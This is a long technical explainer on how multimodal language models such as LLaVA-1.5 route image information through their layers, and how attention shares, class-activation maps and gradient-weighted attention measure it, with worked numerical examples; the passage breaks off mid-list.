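# Attention maps of information flow in multimodal language models: convergence in shallow layers and divergence in deep layers

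## How a multimodal language model processes an image and a question

A multimodal language model is a neural network that takes text together with some other kind of input, usually images, and produces text. A user can give it a photograph and ask for a caption, or ask what color somebody's shirt is. In many of these models, a network trained on images turns the picture into a list of vectors, and an ordinary language model then processes those vectors as though they were words. The language model is a stack of layers, each of which revises the output of the layer below.

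Researchers have several reasons for studying what happens to an image as it passes through the model's layers. Someone who relies on an answer may want to see which part of the image produced it. The models also describe objects that are not in the image, and *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) is one attempt to trace such objects back to particular image vectors. Images also require a lot of computation, because each one takes up hundreds of positions in the input and every layer processes all of them. In *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) cut one model's computation by 45%, with almost no loss of quality, by discarding part of the image early on.

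In *From Redundancy to Relevance*, Xiaofeng Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2024) drew layer-by-layer maps of several such models. They interpreted the maps as showing that information from the image converges in the shallow layers, near the input, and diverges in the deep layers, near the output. They concluded that past a certain layer, which they call the cliff layer, the image no longer contributes to the answer and can be deleted from the computation.

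Whether attention maps like these can support such a claim depends on a few facts about how the network works. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model used in many studies, is a good example.

### From a photograph to 576 image tokens

In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-1.5 by connecting an image encoder called CLIP to a language model called Vicuna through a small network. In one example, the model is given a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a yellow SUV and asked, "What is the color of the shirt that the man is wearing?" Told to reply in a single word or phrase, it correctly answers "Yellow". Because the SUV is also yellow, the answer alone doesn't show which part of the image the model used.

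The software first resizes the photograph to 336 × 336 pixels. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes CLIP's encoder as a stack of 24 layers. The encoder divides the resized image into 24 rows of 24 patches and outputs one vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch, for a total of 576 vectors.

Inside the encoder, every patch can draw on every other patch. *STAR* (2025) contrasts this with the language model, where information moves in one direction only. A vector from a patch of shirt can therefore leave the encoder already carrying information about the car or the whole street. Any map that assigns a vector's score to the patch it came from is imprecise, because the score may partly reflect other parts of the image.

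The projector, the connecting network, then processes the vectors one at a time. Its two layers turn each vector of 1,024 numbers into one of 4,096, the length of the vectors that Vicuna-7B uses for words. The outputs are the image tokens, which lie in the same space as the word vectors but, unlike text tokens, don't correspond to entries in a fixed vocabulary. The original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), had a simpler projector. Its developers first trained the projector alone, with both large networks frozen, so that the language model could use its outputs. They then trained the projector and language model together, keeping the encoder frozen.

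CLIP and the projector produce the same 576 vectors for this photograph whatever the user asks about it.

### The input sequence

Vicuna receives everything as one sequence. The first 35 tokens are the system tokens, a general instruction that is the same for every input. The 576 image tokens come next, ordered row by row from the top left of the picture, followed by the question tokens. The sequence ends with a short marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model predicts the first word of its answer from the marker's last token.

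For the ironing photograph, this comes to roughly 640 positions, about nine tenths of which are image tokens. Longer instructions and answers lower that proportion. Chen and colleagues found that image tokens averaged 64% of the total across a mixture of captioning, question-answering and reasoning tasks. They also count output tokens as a fourth group, because each word of the answer joins the sequence as soon as the model produces it.

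### What one layer does

Each position carries a vector of 4,096 numbers called its hidden state. It starts out as the token itself and changes at each of Vicuna-7B's 32 layers. Zhi Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the change at position i as a sum:

new h(i) = old h(i) + a(i) + f(i)

Here a(i) is the output of the layer's attention step and f(i) is the output of its feed-forward step. The layer adds both to its input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and points out that information added to it stays there unless a later layer removes it.

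The attention step consists of 32 heads per layer, according to *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (2026). The heads work in parallel. Each one multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors per position, of 128 numbers each: a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). To find out how well position j matches what position i is looking for, so to speak, the head takes the dot product of i's query and j's key and scales it down:

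s(i,j) = q(i)·k(j) / √128

It then converts the scores for position i into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

A(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / [exp(s(i,1)) + exp(s(i,2)) + … + exp(s(i,i))]

The result, A(i,j), is the attention weight, which measures how much position i attends to position j in this head of this layer. The exponentials turn moderate differences in score into large differences in weight. If position i can attend to only three positions, with scores of 4, 2 and 1, the weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

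The sum in the denominator stops at i because of the causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. In code, later positions get a score of minus infinity, which the exponential turns into a weight of zero. Language models learn by predicting each next word of a text, and without the mask, a position could use the word it is supposed to predict.

So far the head has only settled proportions. The content comes from the value vectors, which the head mixes according to the weights:

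r(i) = A(i,1)v(1) + A(i,2)v(2) + … + A(i,i)v(i)

Another learned matrix maps r(i) back to 4,096 numbers, and the sum of these outputs over all 32 heads is a(i). Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head copies from is separate from what it copies. The weight A(i,j) describes only where the head copies from. A large weight on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing, so Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, warn against measuring contributions by weights alone.

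When position i attends to position j, information travels from j to i. Papers differ in which index they write first and in whether their arrows follow the attention or the information, so the direction is easy to misread.

The feed-forward step takes the sum h(i) + a(i) at a single position, passes it through two learned matrices with a nonlinear function in between, and adds the result to the same position.

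After layer 32, a final matrix converts the hidden state at the last position into one score for every entry in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In their evaluations of LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues always took the most probable entry. The model adds that entry to the sequence and predicts the next one from that entry's position, repeating this until it produces a stop marker.

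A model with 32 heads in each of its 32 layers produces 1,024 tables of attention weights for one input. The final position alone has about 640 weights in each table, or about 650,000 in total. That is too many to inspect one by one, so every published map is a summary.

### Attention is the only traffic between positions

At the start of layer 1, the final position holds the embedding of the last token of the assistant marker, which is the same for every photograph and question. After layer 32, the model predicts "Yellow" from the hidden state at that position. Everything in that state that is specific to this man and this shirt must have come from other positions.

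Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. Through the mixture r(i), content from a position j enters the state of a different position i. The residual sum combines vectors that belong to the same position. The feed-forward step and the normalization steps, which the formulas above leave out, also work within a single position, and the last matrix uses only the final position. Zhi Zhang and colleagues base their experimental method on this fact. They block attention between two groups of tokens, which cuts the direct connection between them, and see what happens to the answer.

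The color of the shirt might reach the final position directly, if the final position attends to the image tokens. It might also be relayed through a question token, perhaps the one for "shirt". That token first attends to the image tokens, and the final position attends to it in a later layer. Attention in each layer uses the hidden states from the previous layer, so a relay needs at least two layers. Information that a question token gets in layer 10 is available to the final position from layer 11 onward.

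This possibility is important for interpreting attention maps. If the final position gives almost no weight to the image tokens in layer 20, the image may be irrelevant by then, or the question tokens may already hold the relevant information from the image and the final position gets it from them.

Layer 32 is the last layer, so whatever it adds at the image positions has no effect on the answer, because no later layer can use it.

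### Image tokens cannot read a question that follows them

*Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment* (2025) notes that LLaVA-1.5 applies the causal mask to image tokens as well as text tokens. As a result, the bottom-right patch can attend to the whole image while the top-left patch can attend to no other patch, even though an image has no natural first or last patch. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) treats this imbalance as a defect and removes the mask between image tokens.

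The mask also prevents the question from affecting the image tokens. Before layer 1, an image token depends only on the photograph. In layer 1 it can attend only to system tokens, earlier image tokens and itself. None of these contains anything about the question, so the token's hidden state after layer 1 doesn't either. The same argument applies to every later layer, up to layer 32. Each of the 576 image tokens therefore has the same hidden state at a given layer whether the question is about the shirt or the traffic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Understanding*, suspect that this may be one reason such models struggle to count and locate objects.

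A measurement on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, agrees with the derivation. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) took a prompt with the question before the image and added a second copy of the question after it. The second copy left the hidden states of the image tokens unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 1.000 (vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1). A question before the image does change them. Compared with the image on its own, average similarity was 0.86 with the question before the image and 0.91 with the question after it. The system prompt accounts for the shift when the question comes after.

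Suppose a heat map of LLaVA-1.5 highlights the shirt for one question and the cars for another. The question cannot change the image vectors, so the difference must come from later positions, which draw on the same vectors in different ways.

Putting the question before the image would let the image tokens attend to it, but LLaVA-1.5-7B performs poorly with that order. Abhinandan and colleagues found that it then answered "Yes" to everything. On POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a given object is in the picture, it scored 50%, compared with 87% when the question came after the image. Wang and colleagues kept the usual order but changed the mask so that image tokens could attend to the question after them. Training with this mask raised scores on 12 benchmarks by 6.2% on average. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, image tokens attend to one another in both directions. Tokens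 at the top left of the image are therefore no longer at a disadvantage, but image tokens still cannot attend to a question that comes after the image.

Models differ in their number of layers and image tokens, so a layer number or token count means little without the model's name. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, while the 13B version has 40. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which cuts a large picture into several views, uses up to 2,880 image tokens in the setup of *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). InternVL3.5-14B reduces the count by merging each block of four neighboring patches into one, and passes on 256 tokens for a single view, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026).

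## Attention scores as a measure of information flow

Attention weights are an obvious place to look for an image's influence, because the model already computes them and a single run is enough to collect them. Researchers sum and average the weights into one line per group of tokens, and some of their choices in doing so change what the line seems to show.

### From attention weights to a curve

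Take one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and one word of its answer. In each of the layer's 32 heads, the position the model is working on has a row of attention weights that add up to 1. The first step is to average the 32 rows. The second is to add up the averaged weights within each group of tokens: system, image, question, and the part of the answer that the model has already written. This gives each group's attention share:

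share(G) = average over heads of [sum of A(i,j) over all positions j in group G]

For each layer, researchers then average the shares over the words of the answer and over many inputs, and plot the averages against the layer number. The four shares add up to 1 in every layer, so one line can rise only if another falls.

Chen and colleagues, whose method for saving computation is called FastV, use the name "attention allocation" for the share. They also define attention efficiency, which is the share per token:

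efficiency(G) = share(G) / number of tokens in G

Here is an example with invented shares, for the first word of an answer to a 20-token question:

| Group | Tokens | Attention share | Attention efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 35 | 0.85 | 0.0243 |
| Image | 576 | 0.10 | 0.00017 |
| Question | 20 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

In total, the system prompt gets 8.5 times as much attention as the image. Per token, the ratio is about 140, because there are roughly 16 times as many image tokens as system tokens. The image gets twice as much attention as the question in total, but a single question token gets about 14 times as much as a single image token.

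Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. The share measures how much weight the image as a whole has in the mixture of value vectors. Efficiency suits the purpose of FastV, since every token takes about the same computation to process and a token that attracts hardly any attention looks like a poor use of it. But low efficiency doesn't mean that the model ignores the image, because efficiency halves if a model cuts the same picture into twice as many tokens and gives them the same total attention.

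A given input has the same 576 image tokens in every layer, so dividing the image's share by the number of tokens to get its efficiency also can't change where the curve rises or falls.

### FastV's statistics and the anchor hypothesis

Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 image-text pairs from four datasets covering captioning, visual question answering, embodied reasoning and general multimodal reasoning. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B respond to each pair and recorded the attention of every answer token in all 32 layers. They count layers 1 and 2 as shallow and the other 30 as deep.

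In the first two layers, an image token received about half as much attention as a system token. In the deep layers, an image token received on average about 1/472 as much as a system token, and the system prompt received about 85% of the attention.

The figure of 1/472 is a per-token ratio. With 35 system tokens and 576 image tokens, it implies that the whole image got roughly 3% of the attention in the deep layers. By the same arithmetic, the image got about eight times as much attention as the system prompt in the first two layers, so the drop is large both per token and in total.

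The high image share in the first layers is harder to interpret, because it may reflect little more than the number of image tokens. If a position spread its attention evenly over the 631 tokens in the table above, the image would get 91% of it, even though the model hadn't picked out anything in the picture. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Zhining Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a few example images, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the patches.

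To explain the drop, Chen and colleagues suggest that images are highly redundant, and that in the shallow layers the features relevant to the instruction gather on a few "anchor" tokens, which are not image tokens. The deep layers would then attend to the anchors and have little need for the image tokens. Their evidence is a set of attention maps for one response. In the deep layers, these maps show strong vertical lines in the system prompt, meaning that certain tokens there receive high attention from one answer token after another.

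The causal mask rules out part of this explanation. System tokens come before the image and cannot attend to it, so their hidden states are the same for every picture. They therefore can't collect visual information, even though they get 85% of the attention. Later papers call tokens like these attention sinks. The model still needs them for something. When Chen and colleagues deleted the first half of the system prompt, the score on a captioning benchmark fell from about 100 to 17.5, and on two other benchmarks the model no longer gave valid answers.

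Only question tokens and earlier answer tokens could be anchors that hold information from the image, and these two groups together receive the remaining 12% or so of deep-layer attention. The hypothesis may well be right about them, but attention shares can't show whether it is, because they measure which tokens a head copies from, not what information those tokens hold.

### The curves of Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues

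Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues plotted the attention from the answer to system, image and question tokens across 32 layers. The image's share falls quickly in layers 1 to 5 and is roughly flat from layer 6 to layer 31. From about layer 3 on, it is under 2%, well below the shares of the other two groups. At layer 32, the shares of both the image and the question rise sharply.

Their formula differs from FastV's only in leaving out the answer tokens already written, so the system, image and question shares add up to 1 and each looks larger. If the image had 5% of all attention and the earlier answer tokens had 20%, leaving out the answer tokens would raise the image's share to 6.25%. The difference is too small to matter here, and "under 2%" is close to the 3% that FastV's figures imply.

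To explain why the image's share of attention rises in layer 32, the last layer, Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be a "retrospective layer", in which the model attends to the image and the question again before predicting a word. They describe this idea as speculative and unverified. It is possible in principle, since information the final position receives from image tokens in layer 32 still contributes to the prediction. But because the shares add up to 1, the image's share would also rise if attention to the system prompt dropped in that layer.

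The curve is a poor guide to the cliff layer. Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues looked for the layer at which deleting the image tokens stopped hurting accuracy. For LLaVA-1.5, they found it at layer 12 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and deeper on other tasks, whereas attention alone would suggest about layer 3. For at least several layers, then, an image share of under 2% was enough to affect the answers. Zhang and colleagues also point out that attention scores contain no gradients and so can't show how the image features contribute to the output. For this reason, they added a second, gradient-based map.

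### What the averages hide

Suppose that in one layer, 31 heads each give the image 1% of their attention and one head gives it 90%. The average is 3.8%, so this layer would have the same point on the curve as a layer in which every head gives the image 3.8%. But in the first layer, one head passes on almost only visual information, and the other heads don't dilute it because the layer adds the heads' outputs together.

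Specialized heads like this seem to exist. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, had Qwen2.5-VL-7B count black dots. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output for a picture containing a different number of dots, and measured how much the model's preference between the two numbers changed. By their threshold, only 43 of the 784 heads (5.5%) were important. They also describe a class of early-layer heads that extract features such as color and shape directly from image tokens.

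Averaging over the words of an answer causes a different problem, because attention to the image changes as the answer gets longer. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, tracked attention in eight recent models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families as they wrote long solutions. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined steadily, while attention to the model's own earlier text grew. Leng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAVE*, saw the same decline throughout the depth of both Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Part of the decline is arithmetic, since every new token adds a term to the softmax denominator while the number of image tokens stays fixed. A curve averaged over long captions will therefore tend to lie lower than one from single-word answers, even for the same model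 and pictures.

The layer where attention peaks also varies between inputs. For each question in a validation set, *ConFoThinking* (2026) identifies the layer that attends most strongly to the relevant region of the image. The most common peak was layer 22 in Qwen3-VL-4B, for only 18.2% of the questions, and layer 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for 25.9%. Averaging over questions can therefore produce a curve with a broad, low hump even if most individual questions produce a sharp peak.

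### Curves from newer models

The statistics from FastV and from Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues are from 2024 and describe models that are now old. Researchers still rely on them. For example, *Buried in Textual Debt* (2026) cites FastV for the sharp decay of image attention with depth, which it calls well documented. Newer measurements confirm that attention is very uneven, but they show that it changes with depth in a more complicated way.

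*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Dengjia Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) examined how unevenly ten models distribute attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the first token in the sequence, a text token, received 74% of the attention from the question tokens. In InternVL3.5-8B, it received 65%. (FastV measured attention from the answer tokens instead.) Each image took up about 3,300 tokens in Qwen3-VL, so even if all the remaining 26% had gone to the image, the first token would have received over 9,000 times as much attention as the average image token. FastV's ratio was 472, but much of the difference comes from the larger number of image tokens here and from singling out one text token. Attention was less concentrated in the three Gemma 4 models tested, where the top text token received only 10% to 22%, even in the layers that can attend to the whole input.

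The token groups can change from model to model. Leng and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-4B without a default system prompt, so its system share was zero by definition. A finding that the system prompt receives 85% of attention can't carry over to such a setup, regardless of how much attention the first token receives.

Sammani and Deligiannis found that image attention in Qwen3-VL was strongest in the intermediate layers and much weaker in the early and late ones. The 4B version, which has 36 layers, and the 32B version showed the same pattern. This looks quite unlike a curve that starts high and collapses by layer 3, but the two aren't directly comparable because Sammani and Deligiannis took the highest value among the heads of each layer, not the average.

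Zhining Liu and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same model as FastV, but concluded that attention shifts toward the image as depth increases. They divided the average attention per image token by the average over all tokens in the input. For a given input, this equals the image's share of attention multiplied by a constant, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement. It probably comes from how they presented the results. They plotted image and text on different scales, and they compared the deeper layers with layers 6 to 11, where attention to the image is low, instead of with the first two. A rise from 1% to 3% is almost invisible on an axis that runs from 0 to 100%. In their example images, attention in layers 16 to 26 concentrated on the regions that contained the answer, even though image tokens still got less attention on average than text tokens.

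*What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) reports a pattern that could fit most of these descriptions. Attention per image token is highest in the early layers, falls sharply, rises to a second, lower peak in the middle layers and increases again toward the end. Depending on the layers considered, a reader could conclude that image attention decays, peaks in the middle or grows with depth. The paper also describes an exception, in which image tokens get minimal attention in the early layers and more in the deeper ones.

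Some published curves show scores from before the softmax instead of attention shares. In *Look on Demand*, Yang Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that text tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B had about 2.5 times the average pre-softmax score of image tokens. This ratio doesn't determine the ratio of attention weights. Scores of 5 and 2 give weights that differ by a factor of 20, while scores of 0.5 and 0.2, which have the same 2.5 ratio, give a factor of 1.35. The scores can also be negative, as they acknowledge for LLaVA-1.6-7B, which makes sums of scores hard to interpret.

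The task also affects the curve. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) applies a measure like FastV's to both understanding and generating images. The image's share of attention dropped sharply in the deeper layers when the task was to understand a picture, much as in the 2024 result, but attention to image tokens stayed high in all layers when the task was to generate one.

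Small attention shares may also matter more than they seem to. In *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models*, Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-2B with rewards for locating objects consistently and for noticing when a blurred object was no longer visible. The image's average attention share across layers during generation rose by only 2.8 percentage points, while the model's score on a standard captioning benchmark rose from 21.5 to 38.4. The training also changed the projector and the feed-forward layers, so the extra attention may not explain the better captions. Still, a 2.8-point change would barely show on a plot of the four shares.

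## Class-activation maps and gradient-weighted attention

An attention weight doesn't show whether the answer depended on what the head copied. A head that puts only 1% of its weight on an image patch showing a shirt may copy the one feature that makes "Yellow" a better answer than "Blue". Researchers use gradients to find out whether the answer depended on what was copied.

### What a gradient adds

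The gradient of an answer's score with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly. Software calculates it by working backward through the layers after the model has processed an input. If the score of "Yellow" has a gradient of 3 with respect to an attention weight, raising the weight by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.03. If the gradient is zero, small changes to the weight have almost no effect on the score, even if the weight is large.

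*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how gradient-based maps differ from raw attention maps. The raw maps have bright spots on empty background because a few background tokens receive a lot of attention whatever the model is writing. For a word such as "cat" or "horse", the gradients at those tokens are negligible, so the spots disappear from the gradient-based maps.

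Gradients also capture indirect effects. The gradient of the answer's score with respect to a feature in layer 10 reflects everything layers 11 to 32 do with that feature, including passing it on through a question token. The final position's attention to the image does not capture these indirect paths.

Studies of multimodal models use gradients mainly in two ways. Class-activation maps combine gradients with the hidden states to produce a heat map over the image. Gradient-weighted attention combines them with the attention weights to score every pair of positions.

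### From Grad-CAM to LLaVA-CAM

Class-activation maps were developed for image classifiers. A convolutional network, the kind of classifier common at the time, turns a picture into a stack of small grids called channels, each of which responds to some pattern, such as fur or wheels. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, gives each channel k a weight, equal to the average gradient of the class score z over all positions i in the grid. It then adds up the weighted channels:

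α(k) = average over i of ∂z/∂F(i,k)

map(i) = ReLU[α(1)F(i,1) + α(2)F(i,2) + …]

F(i,k) is the value of channel k at position i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting map is bright where the picture contains patterns that raise the class score. Gradient maps tend to be speckled, so Smooth Grad-CAM++, a 2019 variant, adds random noise to several copies of the picture and averages their maps. It also replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted one.

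LLaVA-CAM, which Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues based on this variant, applies the idea inside the language model. Positions are now tokens, and the channels are the 4,096 numbers at each position. To make a map for one layer:

1. Add up the scores of all the tokens in the answer.
2. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the layer's features, just after the normalization step that follows attention.
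3. Turn the gradients into one weight α(k) per channel.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight, add up the channels and apply ReLU.
5. Keep the 576 image positions and arrange them in a 24 × 24 grid.
6. Do the same for several copies of the image with random noise, and average the maps.
7. Divide the average by its largest value, convert it to colors and lay it over the photograph.

Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues chose the place in step 2 because it gave the clearest heat maps. They don't give a formula for step 3, so the example below uses Grad-CAM's average.

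### A 2-by-2 example

Suppose an image has only four tokens and the model has only two channels. For one noisy copy of the image, the features and gradients are:

| Image token | Channel 1: feature | Channel 1: gradient | Channel 2: feature | Channel 2: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Top right | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.3 | 3 | −0.1 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

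The average gradient is 0.2 for channel 1 and −0.1 for channel 2. For the top left token, the weighted sum is 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.7. The sums for the other three tokens are 0, −0.3 and 0.2, and ReLU turns the −0.3 into 0. So the map for this copy is 0.7, 0, 0, 0.2.

If a second noisy copy gives 0.5, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the average of the two copies is 0.6, 0, 0.05 and 0.2. Dividing by 0.6 gives a finished map of 1, 0, 0.08 and 0.33. The top left patch is bright, the bottom right patch is dim and the rest is nearly dark.

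The map depends on the formula used in step 3. In their version of Grad-CAM for multimodal models, Bousselham and colleagues multiply each image token's features by that token's own gradients, rather than by gradients averaged over positions, and add up the positive products. With the numbers in the table, this gives 1.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, or 1, 0.08, 0 and 0.08 after dividing by the maximum. The bottom right patch drops from 29% of the maximum in the first map to 8%.

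### What LLaVA-CAM maps leave out

If every gradient in a deeper layer is a thousand times smaller, the averaged map is 0.0006, 0, 0.00005, 0.0002. Dividing by the maximum gives 1, 0, 0.08, 0.33 again, although the image's influence at this layer is a thousand times weaker.

Dividing each map by its maximum makes it readable but removes the magnitude. A series of LLaVA-CAM maps can therefore show influence moving from one region to another or spreading out, but not decreasing overall. Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues interpret their maps as showing that image tokens contribute little in the deep layers, but how sharp or scattered a map is doesn't indicate how large the contribution is. The maximum for each layer would be more informative on this point than the map, and publishing it would require no extra computation.

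ReLU also removes information. If a patch of blue sky makes "Yellow" less likely as the color of the shirt, it gets the same zero as a patch that has no effect. The map is computed from scores before the softmax, not from probabilities, so a patch that raises the scores of "Yellow" and "Blue" by the same amount can still be bright on the map for "Yellow", even though it doesn't help the model decide between them.

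LLaVA-CAM is also limited by where it takes its features. In Vicuna, the normalized features go only into the feed-forward step, while the residual stream carries the original sum past it. The gradient therefore covers only what the layer's feed-forward step does with the features. If a later layer uses information about the shirt's color directly from the residual stream, the map omits that influence.

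In the extreme case of layer 32, nothing computed at the image positions can affect the answer, so the gradient at each of them is exactly zero. Yet Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues report that many features contribute in this layer, and they cite this as support for their idea that it is a "retrospective layer". The map could still be bright if the channel weights in step 3 came from other positions, such as the final one. It would then show where the image features resemble the features that support the answer at the final position, not where they influence the answer.

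### Token Activation Map

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, build on this kind of resemblance. Their method, TAM, takes the hidden state h(i) of each image token after the last layer and compares it with the row w of the output matrix that belongs to a given word:

raw map(i) = ReLU[h(i)·w(word)]

The model normally uses this matrix only at positions where it has to predict a word. Applying it to other hidden states, a technique called the logit lens, shows which words would score highest as the next word at those positions. The raw map for "fork" is bright at image tokens where "fork" would score high. Li and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM gives the same map in their setup, because the gradient of a word's score with respect to the last features is proportional to the word's row in the matrix.

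TAM's main correction to earlier methods, including LLaVA-CAM, is to remove the influence of other words from each word's map. The maps of related words in a caption overlap. In one example, the map for "fork" also highlights regions that belong to "plate", a word that appears earlier in the caption. TAM averages the maps of all earlier words in the prompt and answer, giving more weight to those most related to "fork". It then scales this average to fit the "fork" map as closely as possible and subtracts it from that map. It skips earlier occurrences of the same token, so that the map for a first "fork" doesn't cancel the map for a second.

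A filter then removes isolated bright dots. It sorts the nine values in each 3 × 3 window and averages them, giving the middle values the most weight.

Li and colleagues tested the maps on captions by Qwen2-VL-2B. For words that name objects, they measured the overlap between the bright region and a person's outline of the object, as a percentage of the area the two cover together. TAM scored 27.4%, Grad-CAM 21.2% and raw attention 8.2%. For words like "the", which shouldn't light up anything, 68% of the picture stayed dark with TAM and 52% with Grad-CAM. These scores measure whether a map looks right to a person, which Li and colleagues distinguish from whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

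*Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) attributes the overlap between maps to the hidden state that produces each word, which already contains information from the earlier words. But the only hidden states in the formula for the raw map are those of the image tokens, which come before the caption and so cannot attend to it. It seems more likely that related words such as "fork" and "plate" have similar rows in the output matrix, so the same image tokens score high for both.

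The formula also limits what a TAM map can explain, because it relies on the image tokens' hidden states after the last layer, which the model itself never uses. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes TAM as visualizing the direct contribution of image tokens to a word, and treats a map for "car" that is dark everywhere as a sign that the model wrote "car" out of linguistic habit. But the model could have used information about the car from the image tokens in layer 15, even if those tokens no longer resemble the word "car" by layer 32. TAM may still be a good way to locate objects, since image vectors that resemble "fork" tend to be where the fork is.

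### DEX-AR

Bousselham and colleagues found another problem with TAM. In the sentence "A gray cat is sitting next to an orange cat", TAM's raw map is identical for both cats because it uses the same image tokens and matrix row each time. Their method, DEX-AR, makes a new map each time the model generates a token.

In each layer, DEX-AR applies the output matrix to the hidden state at the final position, which gives a provisional score for the next word. It computes the gradient of this score with respect to that layer's attention weights from the final position to the image tokens, and keeps the positive values. Each head gets a weight equal to its largest gradient for an image token minus its largest gradient for a text token, or zero if the difference is negative. The map is the weighted sum of the positive gradients over all heads and layers.

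Only this total is rescaled for display, so a layer with tiny gradients adds little to the map. LLaVA-CAM would make the same layer look as strong as any other.

A similar comparison between image and text assigns a weight to each answer token, which helps distinguish visual words from filler. In a caption of a cluttered scene, LLaVA split "suitcase" into "suit" and "case". The map for "suit" highlighted the suitcases, while the map for "case" was empty, because the model could complete the word from the text alone.

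With LLaVA-1.5 on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with outlined objects, DEX-AR reached an overlap of 36.3%, compared with 28.9% for Grad-CAM and 19.1% for raw attention. When DEX-AR neither combined layers nor dropped negative gradients, its overlap was 24.5%.

DEX-AR measures only attention from the final position to the image tokens, so it misses visual information that reaches the final position through question tokens. It also uses the gradient without multiplying it by the attention weight, so a connection that the model barely uses can get a high value if increasing its attention weight would raise the score.

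### Gradient-weighted attention

Gradient-weighted attention does include this multiplication. For a layer with heads h, the score of the connection from position j to position i is:

I(i,j) = | sum over h of A_h(i,j) × ∂L/∂A_h(i,j) |

A_h(i,j) is the attention weight. L is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so it is near zero when that probability is near one.

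The product of weight and gradient estimates what would happen if the weight were zero. The gradient is the change in loss per unit of weight, and going from A to zero is a change of −A. For small changes, a straight line is a good approximation to the loss, so:

(loss without the connection) − (loss with it) ≈ −A × ∂L/∂A

Suppose a question token gives an image token an attention weight of 0.02, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight is −3. The product is −0.06, so cutting the connection should raise the loss by about 0.06. A weight of 0.74 with a gradient of zero gets a score of zero.

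Because the formula adds the heads' contributions before taking the absolute value, it estimates the effect of cutting the connection in all heads of the layer at once. If one head contributes 0.05 and another −0.04, the score is 0.01. Taking absolute values first would give 0.09, which measures the total size of the two contributions even though they mostly cancel. In either case, the score doesn't show whether the connection helps or hurts.

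The approximation can fail badly when the model is confident. Suppose "Yellow" and "Blue" are the only plausible answers and the score of "Yellow" is 8 points higher. Its probability is then 0.9997, and small changes in the scores barely affect the loss. If one connection contributes 10 points to the lead, in proportion to its weight, and everything else reduces the lead by 2, removing that connection would put "Blue" ahead by 2 points. The loss would rise from nearly 0 to 2.13, but the estimated increase is 0.003, more than 600 times too small.

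Redundancy causes a similar error. If two patches of the shirt each provide enough evidence for "Yellow", losing either one changes little, so both can get low scores even though losing both would change the answer. Adding up the individual scores doesn't fix this, and a photograph with 576 tokens probably contains many such duplicates.

The estimate also assumes that all other attention weights stay the same, as they do when an experiment sets a weight to zero after the softmax. If a token is deleted before the softmax, its weight goes to the remaining tokens, and the effect may be quite different. Finally, the loss is based on the correct answer, so when the model answers "Blue" and the truth is "Yellow", the scores describe what affected the probability of "Yellow", not why the model chose "Blue".

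### From label words to image tokens

The use of this formula to trace information flow through layers comes from research on text. Lean Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied in-context learning, in which a prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new case. In a prompt for classifying film reviews, each example is a review followed by a label word, "Positive" or "Negative". They measured three averages in each of the 48 layers of GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters:

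- the mean score of connections from the example text to the label words
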